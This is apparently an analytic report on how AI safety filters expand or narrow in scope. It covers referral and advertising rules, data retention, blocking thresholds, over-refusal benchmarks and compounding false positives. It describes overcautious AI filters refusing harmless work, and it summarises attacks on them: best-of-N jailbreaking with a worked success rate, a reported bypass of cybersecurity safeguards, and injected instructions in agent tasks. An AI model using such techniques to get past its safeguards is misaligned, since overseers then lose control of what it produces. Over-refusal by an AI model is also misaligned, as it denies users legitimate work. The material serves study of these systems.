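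Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the looser referral rule as a promise made after the shooting. But OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had begun working with experts on the rule "several months ago", which suggests that the change began before the attack. The new promises included a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, since the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence for human review. In the letter, OpenAI announced no change to those thresholds, only to the referral rule, which determines which reviewed cases go to the police.

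In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) replaced "may refer" with a firmer statement that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, "we notify law enforcement". Some people thought the company was still reporting too little. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites press reports of alarm among OpenAI employees. That September, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had also refused to give the government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

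Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for referral to the police, because a ban only takes away a chatbot. The flag was already meant to protect the public from violence, and calling the police serves the same purpose. But a referral has far more serious consequences for the user than a ban, and it requires reviewers to judge whether a person is dangerous, which is harder than deciding whether a conversation broke the rules. The flexible rule lets them make that judgment with less evidence of a plan, but novelists and angry teenagers also describe violence without a date or a target. Human review matters a great deal because most flags for a rare danger can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate.

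It is hard to tell how well that review works. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports about child safety that OpenAI sent to the American clearing house for such cases. Neither figure shows how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative about a violent threat, or how many of those warnings were mistaken.

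### Where adverts may appear

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts on American adults using ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to keep the adverts away from sensitive topics "like health, mental health or politics". To do this, the company had to detect what each conversation was about.

The version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* dated 20 November 2026 divides conversations unsuitable for adverts into two groups. The first, "brand-unsafe contexts", protects advertisers. It includes breaches of OpenAI's usage policies and subjects found in many safety taxonomies, such as weapons, hacking and self-harm, but also profanity, gambling and contentious social issues. The second, "sensitive user contexts", protects users who disclose such things as grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. Qualifying advertisers can also supply "negative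 phrases" to keep their adverts away from particular subjects, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*.

Topic detection therefore helps decide where adverts appear. These policies do not specify whether OpenAI reuses its safety classifiers or their flags for this. The overlap in categories does not prove that it does, because the company could run a separate classifier with a similar list. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the advertising systems as separate from the chat model, but safety filters are also separate from the chat model, so this does not rule out reuse. According to the same page, OpenAI does reuse its age-prediction system to withhold adverts from accounts that the system identifies as belonging to minors.

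Users also have an interest in this screening. Few people would want a holiday advert below a message about a dying parent, and OpenAI has to examine the conversation to avoid that. The brand-unsafe list protects advertisers' reputations instead. If safety flags do feed it, OpenAI is now using flags it created to prevent harm for a new purpose, even though the company publishes the rules.

Advertising also gives OpenAI a reason to define sensitive topics narrowly, because it cannot sell an advert in a conversation it has excluded. The wording on health has already narrowed. In February it covered health in general, while the November policy covers a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and significant distress involving a specific person. The November policy also lets OpenAI approve some American health advertisers, such as hospitals and insurers. A general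 question about cholesterol now appears eligible for adverts. This change would not affect safety if advertising had a separate classifier, but if the two systems shared a threshold, raising it to sell more adverts would also weaken the safety filter.

### Thirty days of business conversations

Anthropic changed how long it keeps the conversations that its filter checks. Some businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company did not store their requests or Claude's answers once Claude had responded. From 9 June 2026, it required these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability. Chatbot subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

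Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it will miss this pattern, as well as cyberattacks split into innocent-looking steps.

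When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic pledged not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or "for any non-safety-related purpose". This rules out using the data for marketing or ordinary product development. It does not clearly rule out retraining the classifiers, since Anthropic also said the data would help it reduce false positives, which may involve retraining. It also does not clearly rule out searching the data for signs of distillation, which Anthropic treats as a safety risk but which also threatens its sales.

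Anthropic's *Covered Models* calls the 30 days a minimum, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, if the automated systems flag a session, the company may keep it for up to two years, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. A false positive could therefore extend storage of a harmless conversation from 30 days to two years.

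Outsiders can check only parts of the pledge. Anthropic says its staff cannot read stored conversations by default, and that it records all human access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Eligible customers can also get audit logs and control their own encryption keys. These records can show that someone opened a conversation, but they may not show why, or what automated systems did with the text. An earlier version of Anthropic's retention page referred readers to a technical white paper on the risks and privacy controls, but the later version does not mention it.

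A customer could put invented facts in its requests and see whether later Claude models know them. If one did, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but the test could easily miss a breach because models do not remember everything in their training data. An independent auditor could learn more by comparing the access log with the reasons staff gave for access and tracing which datasets Anthropic used to train each model and classifier.

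Retention served the filter's existing purpose but removed a protection that some customers had relied on, so it is closer to Naarttijärvi's safeguard rollback than to a change of purpose. Business customers objected, and Anthropic partly reversed the retention requirement less than three months after the launch, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Banks and other regulated firms had found it hard to let an outside company store their data.

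The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns of misuse, but it sends the flags to the customer's own staff for review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, although Anthropic can withdraw this option. Other business customers remain under the 30-day rule.

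This arrangement reduces the need to trust Anthropic's promise to use the data only for safety, but it also sends an employee's flagged requests to their employer. Anthropic has good reasons for it, since a bank's or law firm's own reviewers may already have permission to read confidential material that outsiders may not. But the promise covers only Anthropic's conduct, so any limits on an employer using the flags in a disciplinary case or performance review would have to come from employment law, privacy law or the employer's own rules.

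## Why scope grows and when it has been cut back

Whoever runs a filter has to decide how likely harm must be before the filter blocks a request. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to block a harmless request compared with allowing a harmful one, so a threshold that suits one purpose can be badly wrong for another.

### The blocking rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of letting a harmful one through (a false negative), and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

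(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this threshold that also covers correct decisions that have costs. In the simple version, only the ratio of the two costs matters, so neither needs a dollar value.

If missing a weapons request is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, or about 0.1%. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

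With the lower threshold, a filter can work as intended even when most of the people it blocks are harmless. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In one example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount. Given the example's other figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 payment only if it is above about 40%.

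Suppose a company expands a weapons filter to also block insults to its sponsor, but leaves the threshold at 0.001. A wrong block does one unit of harm and a missed insult does five. If 1,000 requests each have a 1% chance of producing an insult, the filter blocks them all. This prevents about ten insults, which would have done about 50 units of harm, but the wrong blocks do about 990. If each request had instead had a 1% chance of helping someone build a weapon, allowing them all would have done about 10,000 units of harm, and blocking them would have been right.

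The mistake is easy to miss because a classifier's score is often not the true probability. Developers may train the classifier on data with a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Elkan gives a formula to correct for this. If half the training examples are harmful but only one in 10,000 real requests is, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.0009, just below the weapons threshold. If insults were equally rare, the sponsor rule should act only on scores above about 0.9995. An employee who saw a cut-off of 0.9 in the settings might well think it required strong evidence and reuse it.

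### Whose costs count

The rule gives the best threshold overall only if it counts the harm to everyone, and a company may count only the harm to itself. An insult embarrasses the company, which bears the full five units of harm. A wrong block mostly wastes the user's time. If the company bears only a tenth of that harm, its preferred threshold falls from 0.17 to 0.1/5.1, or about 0.02. It will then block many requests that it would have allowed if it had to compensate users.

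Self-interest can also make a filter too lax, because the victims of a weapon are mostly members of the public. If the company suffered all of the harm from wrong blocks but only 1% of the harm from a miss, its preferred weapons threshold would rise from 0.001 to about 0.09. Without outside pressure, a company might block too much in order to protect its brand while doing too little to protect the public. Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity make the company bear more of the harm from misses, and customer cancellations do the same for wrong blocks.

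### The June 2026 redeployment

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government made it much more damaging for the company to miss a harmful request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

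Anthropic's explanation of why this bypass was minor depends on the filter's safety margin. The company sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to search for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. The filter blocks both groups and the safety margin around them.

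The margin catches harmful requests that score lower than they should. It also limits attackers who get slightly past the filter, because they reach only the answers in the margin, which are unlikely to help with an attack. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic said that the Amazon technique reached only this borderline area, that several less capable models could produce the same results, and that the work involved was routine defence. It nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

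If that account is right, the missed requests had done little harm to the public but had left Anthropic without its two newest models for almost three weeks. The extra wrong blocks mainly inconvenienced programmers, for a few minutes at a time. A company that compares those two consequences will widen its filter even if the danger has not changed. This is among the clearest cases in which blame or official pressure appears to have expanded an AI filter, because Anthropic reported both the pressure and the inconvenience its users would face.

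However, Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, and the government may have seen it differently. A technique that turns up within three days could be a sign of worse ones to come, even if its first results are harmless. The filter's purpose also stayed the same, so widening its coverage was not function creep in Koops's sense.

The response could still encourage further growth. A safety margin works as a buffer only if people tolerate some intrusions into it. If every intrusion leads to a repair, the margin becomes part of the area the company must defend, and the company needs another margin outside it. A severity scale for bypasses, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, might interrupt this process. The draft scores how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone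 can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's description, the June technique would have scored low at least on added ability.

The broader filter may have affected later test results. At launch, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line coding tasks. By September, the gap between their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was 5.1 points. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes this gap to cybersecurity safeguards acting on unrelated tasks. The new classifier could explain part of the increase, but the underlying model had changed too.

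In other cases, it is harder to tell what caused the expansion. OpenAI had apparently begun work on its looser rule for police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, although the rule looked like a response to it.

### Legal demands and cheap additions

Copyright owners have pushed for AI filters to cover more, as film studios once did with Cleanfeed. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, at the end of September 2025, and users immediately made clips of famous cartoon characters. Rights-holders objected, and within days the company promised them more control over how their characters were used. Users soon complained that Sora was refusing many more requests.

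Plaintiffs can also cite an existing filter as a reason to widen it. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, they pointed out that it already used technical measures against violence and nudity, and argued that it could protect their characters as well. This was an allegation, not a court's finding, but it closely resembles the argument that succeeded against BT.

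Filters probably grow more often than they shrink because of who asks for changes. The ease of such additions doesn't explain the pattern, since removing a rule is just as easy when a guard model reads its policy as text. A rights-holder or a sponsor knows exactly which category it wants filtered, has lawyers and will notice if the filter fails. The people a new rule wrongly blocks are scattered, and many will reword the question and move on.

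### When harmful examples become rare

People may also widen a category without being asked. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) used seven experiments with a total of 342 Harvard students to test whether people expand a concept when they see fewer instances of it.

In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st and stayed there. Students in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while the first group's judgements barely changed.

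The effect persisted when students were told that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots dropped abruptly instead of gradually. It also persisted when students were asked to stay consistent and $10 was offered to each of the five most consistent, although the bonus seems to have weakened it. When blue dots became more common, the students' concept of blue narrowed.

Two further experiments used judgements closer to those of a content reviewer. In one, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and started to see milder faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In an ambiguous proposal, researchers might give volunteers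 a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

This would offer one mechanism for the concept creep that Haslam described, and it could plausibly happen in a safety team. Suppose a filter works well, so the staff who review flagged conversations see fewer real threats. They might begin to label angry jokes as threats, and the company might then train the next classifier on those labels. The shift would have to come through people, because a classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold gives the same text the same result however rare real threats become.

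However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, finds the opposite effect, with people missing a higher share of targets when targets are rare. A luggage screener, for example, would be more likely to overlook a weapon after hours of ordinary bags. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, explains that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. Levari's finding therefore applies most readily to reviewers who get little feedback. None of these experiments involved AI moderation staff, so the effect Levari found is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of growth in AI filters.

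### Filters that became narrower

Anthropic's record in the months after June 2026 is strong evidence that filters can shrink despite these pressures. On 7 August, the company made the largest cut it has reported for Fable 5, an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

Raising a filter's threshold narrows it but also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic mainly tried to make the classifier more accurate. Under the original filter, a question about a child's blood test and a question about growing a virus could get the same decision because both were about biology. The rewritten rules and the retraining helped the classifier tell them apart. In the blocking rule, the costs stayed the same and the estimates of p improved. If the estimate for the blood test drops from 1% to 0.01%, the request passes even with a threshold of 0.1%.

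Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design after the update, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that reads requests more accurately can't always tell these uses apart, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might type the same words. The company said the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. The 85% figure therefore shows a large gain for users, but not whether any protection was lost.

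Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released between the June suspension and the August update, got narrower filters for a different reason. Anthropic had avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks, and it was far behind Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into attacks, though it came close at finding them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model's cybersecurity classifiers should intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filter would block, but still stop them from writing exploits, testing a network by attacking it, or scanning compiled programs for flaws.

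In this case a miss would do less harm, so the blocking rule supports a higher threshold. By the same reasoning, the filter should widen again if a later Opus model becomes good at attacks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, expects this approach to work only for a while, because general improvements raise a model's cybersecurity skills even without special training.

Fable's own filters narrowed again in November. When Anthropic first tested Fable 5.2, the filters stepped in less than half as often as they had on Fable 5.1, a drop of roughly 55% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and the company said the safeguards were as robust as before. The cybersecurity cut may have undone much of the growth from June. But the comparison is with Fable 5.1, so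 it does not show whether programmers are now wrongly blocked less often than on launch day.

OpenAI began to loosen some restrictions in early 2025. In February it removed many of the orange warnings that ChatGPT had attached to messages that might break its rules, although the chatbot still refused some requests. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that it was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. ChatGPT could now make pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out.

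That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions and said an adult mode would arrive in December, though OpenAI later postponed it. Only weeks earlier, the company had expanded its controls in another area by routing emotional conversations to other models. OpenAI's announcements included no before-and-after count of blocks, so these changes are harder to measure than Anthropic's.

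### What the cuts have in common

In most of these cases users could see the block. Fable 5 showed a notice when it switched models, and ChatGPT's orange warnings were hard to miss. When ChatGPT broke off at the name "David Mayer", users noticed within days and OpenAI removed that block. A visible block gives people something specific to complain about, which the hidden word list used to filter C4 did not.

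The complaints also came from customers the companies wanted to keep, such as programmers, doctors and scientists, who pay for advanced models and can take their work elsewhere. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in The Batch, presents Opus 5 as an answer to many of Claude users' concerns about Fable 5, such as frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's weaker ability to exploit vulnerabilities, so complaints may have influenced the timing or design without being the main cause.

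Wrong blocks were also easy to count, because Anthropic could compare fallbacks before and after an update and outsiders could run their own tests. The testing company Vals AI measured Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter blocked, and 55.56% when those questions counted as failures. Counting blocked questions as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's main index by only about a fifth of a point, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed a serious problem for scientists.

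These features may partly reflect which cases become public. A company that quietly relaxed a hidden filter would leave little evidence, so the record will consist mostly of visible reductions. Most of the measured cuts also come from one company within half a year. That company had started with an unusually wide margin, so some narrowing was likely once it had more time to refine the classifiers.

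Anthropic made Fable 5's limits on AI development visible, but neither that nor loud objections led it to remove them. Retraining the filter could satisfy a doctor who wanted help with lab results, because Anthropic had never meant to block that work, but not a developer who wanted help building a competing frontier model, which it did mean to block. All of Anthropic's reductions corrected how a filter served an existing purpose, and none removed the purpose itself. OpenAI came closer to dropping a rule altogether when it allowed pictures of public figures.

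## What each added purpose costs in wrong refusals

Each new category gives a filter another way to flag a harmless request. A company can set every threshold sensibly and still wrongly block far more requests than before, because the errors of separate categories add up.

### How small error rates add up

Let f_i be the false positive rate of category i. A harmless request gets through only if every category passes it. If the categories make their errors independently, the chance of that is the product of all the terms (1 − f_i), so the combined false positive rate is

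1 − ∏(1 − f_i).

A filter's overall rate of wrong refusals is at most the sum of its categories' separate rates, and is close to that sum when the rates are small and the errors are independent. Suppose each category wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. A filter with four categories then wrongly flags 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.40%, of them. One with fourteen, the number in Llama Guard 3, wrongly flags about 1.39%.

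Those figures are for a single request. In a session of 20 harmless requests, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 7.7% with four categories and about 24% with fourteen.

Equal rates are a simplification, and one vague category can cause more wrong refusals than all the others combined. If thirteen categories each have a wrong-refusal rate of 0.1% and a fourteenth has a rate of 2%, the combined rate is about 3.3%. Categories that depend on facts outside the text, such as defamation, are likely to have the higher rate.

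A company can also keep the total from rising, for example by allowing the whole filter to flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, however many categories it has. With fourteen categories sharing that limit equally, each could flag only about 0.007%. To stay within the limit, the company would have to raise the thresholds as it added purposes, so the filter would miss more harmful requests instead of wrongly refusing more harmless ones.

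### Overlapping errors

In practice, several categories often wrongly flag the same request. A nurse's question about a fatal dose of paracetamol might set off the categories for self-harm, drugs and medical advice together, but the nurse sees only one block. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives limits that hold however the errors overlap. The combined error rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of all the rates. If fourteen categories each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag between 0.1% (if all fourteen make identical mistakes) and 1.4% (if no two flag the same harmless request).

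Where a filter falls in that range probably depends on what the company adds. Adding a new purpose is likely to cause more wrong refusals than dividing an existing one more finely. When Meta split violence and hate into two categories, both covered much the same text as the old one, so many of their errors would coincide. But a filter for bomb-making would not have blocked a request to compare two phones, so if the company adds a rule against naming competitors, nearly every mistake under that rule affects a request that the filter used to allow.

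Overlap also has a benefit. If several categories cover the same harmful request, it gets through only when all of them miss it.

### What the reviewers see

Suppose one request in 10,000 is seriously harmful and the filter catches 95% of these. Suppose also that the company adds ten categories that catch no further serious harm. The new categories may catch real copyright or brand violations, but the table below leaves those out.

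| | 4 categories | 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.40% | 1.39% |
| Sessions of 20 harmless requests with a wrong flag | 7.7% | 24% |
| Wrong flags per million requests | about 3,990 | about 13,900 |
| Serious harms caught per million requests | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Review time at two minutes per flag | 136 hours | 467 hours |

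The filter finds serious harm as well as it did before, but reviewers now read about 147 flags for each real case, up from 43. The company has to hire more reviewers, give each flag less time or leave some unread. Long runs of false alarms may also make reviewers worse at the job, since people tend to miss a higher share of targets when those targets are rare.

Most of this damage comes from putting all the flags in one queue. If a single category with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches all the serious harm, about 8.7% of its flags are correct, however many other categories the company adds. Separate queues therefore protect reviewers, provided the software records which category caused each flag, but they don't reduce the extra refusals users get.

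### Measured rates for weapons filters

A filter's error rate can change greatly while its purpose stays the same, as happened with Anthropic's weapons filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype whose thresholds favoured security over convenience. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The team then wrote many more descriptions of harmless content, varied the training data and reset the thresholds. The improved method used the same rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

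The team also trained a version with rules on chemical weapons alone. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If each of the four kinds of weapon had that rate and the errors were independent, the formula would give about 1.5%, close to the 1.74% for all four. This could easily be a coincidence, because the two sets of rules differed in more than the number of weapons they covered, and the 1.74% is a total while the 0.38 points is an increase over a model with no filter.

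The later system built by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. This is a closer comparison than the one with the earlier figure of 0.38%, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but paid testers found ways past them more often than past the final system.

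These production figures count all refusals, including correct ones. If one request in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the filter caught them all, a fifth of the refusals in the 0.05% would be correct. The actual share is unknown because nobody labelled the traffic independently. Still, the figures show that a team can greatly reduce the errors of one purpose with a year of work. A company that adds ten purposes would have to repeat much of that work for each one, and it may have less reason to do so for a brand rule than for nerve agents.

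### Benchmarks for over-refusal

To measure wrong refusals, researchers write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because few requests in ordinary traffic do. The best-known early collection is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

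Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories. Across the models they tested, those that rejected more of the harmful prompts usually rejected more of the harmless ones too. FalseReject, which appeared in 2025, has 16,000 prompts in 44 safety-related categories.

Developers now use such collections to set thresholds as well as to compare models. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while staying within limits on wrong refusals. They allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on real conversations with several turns, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That is a reasonable choice for a weapons filter, but it means that people whose normal work sounds dangerous are wrongly refused more often.

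XSTest no longer separates the better guard models very well. In tests by Hoover and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 88.8% on it and the best version of DynaGuard had 93.6%, although Google's ShieldGemma had only 60.2%. F1 combines wrong flags with misses, so these scores do not give the rate of wrong refusals.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an attempt to train filters on these boundary cases. For each type of harmful request, the developers generated a harmless counterpart with the same vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, shares words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" with a question about investigating fires. Almost half of the 1.26 million training records were harmless prompts of this sort. Across seven safety benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

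The developers then reviewed 1,420 apparent failures against their own rules. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to mistakes in the benchmarks, which had labelled prompts such as "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. But they counted 97% of the wrong flags as real errors, even though it would have suited them to blame the benchmarks.

HaloGuard has 29 policies on harmful content, including copyright, defamation and politically sensitive material. If the policies made independent errors at equal rates, a combined wrong-refusal rate of 4.3% would mean about 0.15% for each policy. The 0.1% in the worked example is therefore a plausible size, although benchmark prompts are harder than ordinary traffic and do not test all 29 policies evenly.

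These collections are much less useful for measuring wrong refusals caused by purposes unrelated to harm. OR-Bench's categories include violence, self-harm and deception, but not copyright or brand rules. A filter could score well on OR-Bench and still block every customer who mentions a rival airline.

### Several policies in one prompt

Guard models that take their policy as text can handle several purposes at once, but seem to do so less accurately. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) compared two ways of using a language model to check comments against four policies. One used a separate prompt for each policy, and the other used a single prompt containing all four. On the same test comments, the combined prompt was 2.6–10.9% less accurate with one Google model and 2.2–13.7% less accurate with another. Accuracy was lower for policies near the end of the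 combined prompt than when each had its own prompt.

Companies have a financial reason to accept the combined prompt's lower accuracy. Checking 50,000 comments would have cost about $762 with the combined prompt and about $1,137 with separate prompts that included worked examples. The accuracy figures don't show whether the extra mistakes were wrong flags or misses.

OpenAI set a stricter test for gpt-oss-safeguard, giving the model several policies with each text and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The larger version passed 46% of the time and the smaller one 44%. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores. If there were four policies with independent errors, a model that was right about each policy 82% of the time would get all four right about 45% of the time. But when an application blocks a text for violating any policy,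 a single wrong verdict can make its decision wrong, so per-policy accuracy would overstate how well the filter works.

Hoover and colleagues found a similar decline on their test of house rules, where an unmodified Qwen3 model from Alibaba became less accurate as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. When they built their training data, they had a larger model label each conversation one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules best.

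More rules also make the prompt longer, so these results do not separate the effect of adding a purpose from the effect of adding text. Forty rules about weapons might cause as many errors as forty rules about weapons, discounts and tone of voice. The distinction may not matter much to a business that just wants to add a rule.

### A filter in a new job

A filter that works well for its original purpose can be much weaker at a new one, even if it blocks just as many harmless requests. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 as a safeguard for AI agents, models that act through tools such as email and banking software. On 60 hand-labelled actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the rest. Ray then tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. The tasks include injected instructions, which are commands an attacker hides in text the agent will read. Llama Guard 3 flagged only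 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the harmless instructions.

A business that reused the filter this way would wrongly refuse ordinary requests at about the same rate but get far less protection. The samples are small (the AgentDojo test had 35 injected instructions and 97 ordinary ones), and the filter saw each instruction without the surrounding conversation. The direction of the result is still unsurprising, because "Transfer the balance to this account" is harmless by the standards of a taxonomy about violence and hate, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it.

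Average scores can hide this kind of failure. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model for agents with editable policies, which judged 91.78% of about 80,000 test records correctly. In the part of the test on recognising vulnerable computer code, it correctly classified 96.86% of single functions but only 50.00% of functions that came in pairs. A model that called every function safe would get half of the pairs right if one function in each pair was vulnerable, and about 97% of the single functions right if only 3% of them were. The 96.86% score is therefore poor evidence that the filter can find vulnerabilities at all.

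New purposes also tend to start with few examples, which makes thresholds hard to set. Ray tried a method that sets the threshold from a classifier's scores on known violations. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down, counting from the lowest, where n is the number of examples and δ is the tolerated miss rate. With about 17 examples and a δ of 5%, the position rounds down to zero and the rule blocks everything. With a δ of 10%, one classifier missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. A company that adds a category after a single embarrassing incident is in much the same position, because it has hardly any data and strongly wants to avoid another miss.

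One wrong block can make an agent fail a whole task. Ray ran a small agent through 949 simulated tasks with and without a filter that gave each action a single risk score covering safety, security, privacy, authorisation and financial rules. The filter reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the agent completed 18% of tasks instead of 25%.

The loss was clearest in the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without the filter. There the filter blocked 85% of actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26% to 16%. The filter was crude and the agent weak, so little can be inferred about commercial products from the size of the loss. But the result is one of the few measurements of how much work wrong blocks leave unfinished, which a false positive rate does not capture.

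### Who gets the wrong refusals

A filter can have a low average false positive rate and still wrongly flag one group's requests often. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of all requests, all of them from chemists, who send one request in 200. A chemist's request then has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged. Sharma and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern, in which wrong refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their linear probe, the part of the later system that needs less compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did.

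At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology queries and interrupted many coding tasks, but someone who used the model to plan holidays might never have seen a fallback.

Language matters even more in some guard models. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The paper's text compares these rates with a 4.3% average on English benchmarks, but its table of results by language gives 22.1% for English. Even compared with the higher English figure, harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages were wrongly flagged about three times as often.

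The developers traced part of the problem to the training data. In an early version they had translated only the harmful prompts, so the model learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. Translating harmless prompts as well reduced the problem, but a model five times as large still wrongly flagged 60.7% of Indic prompts.

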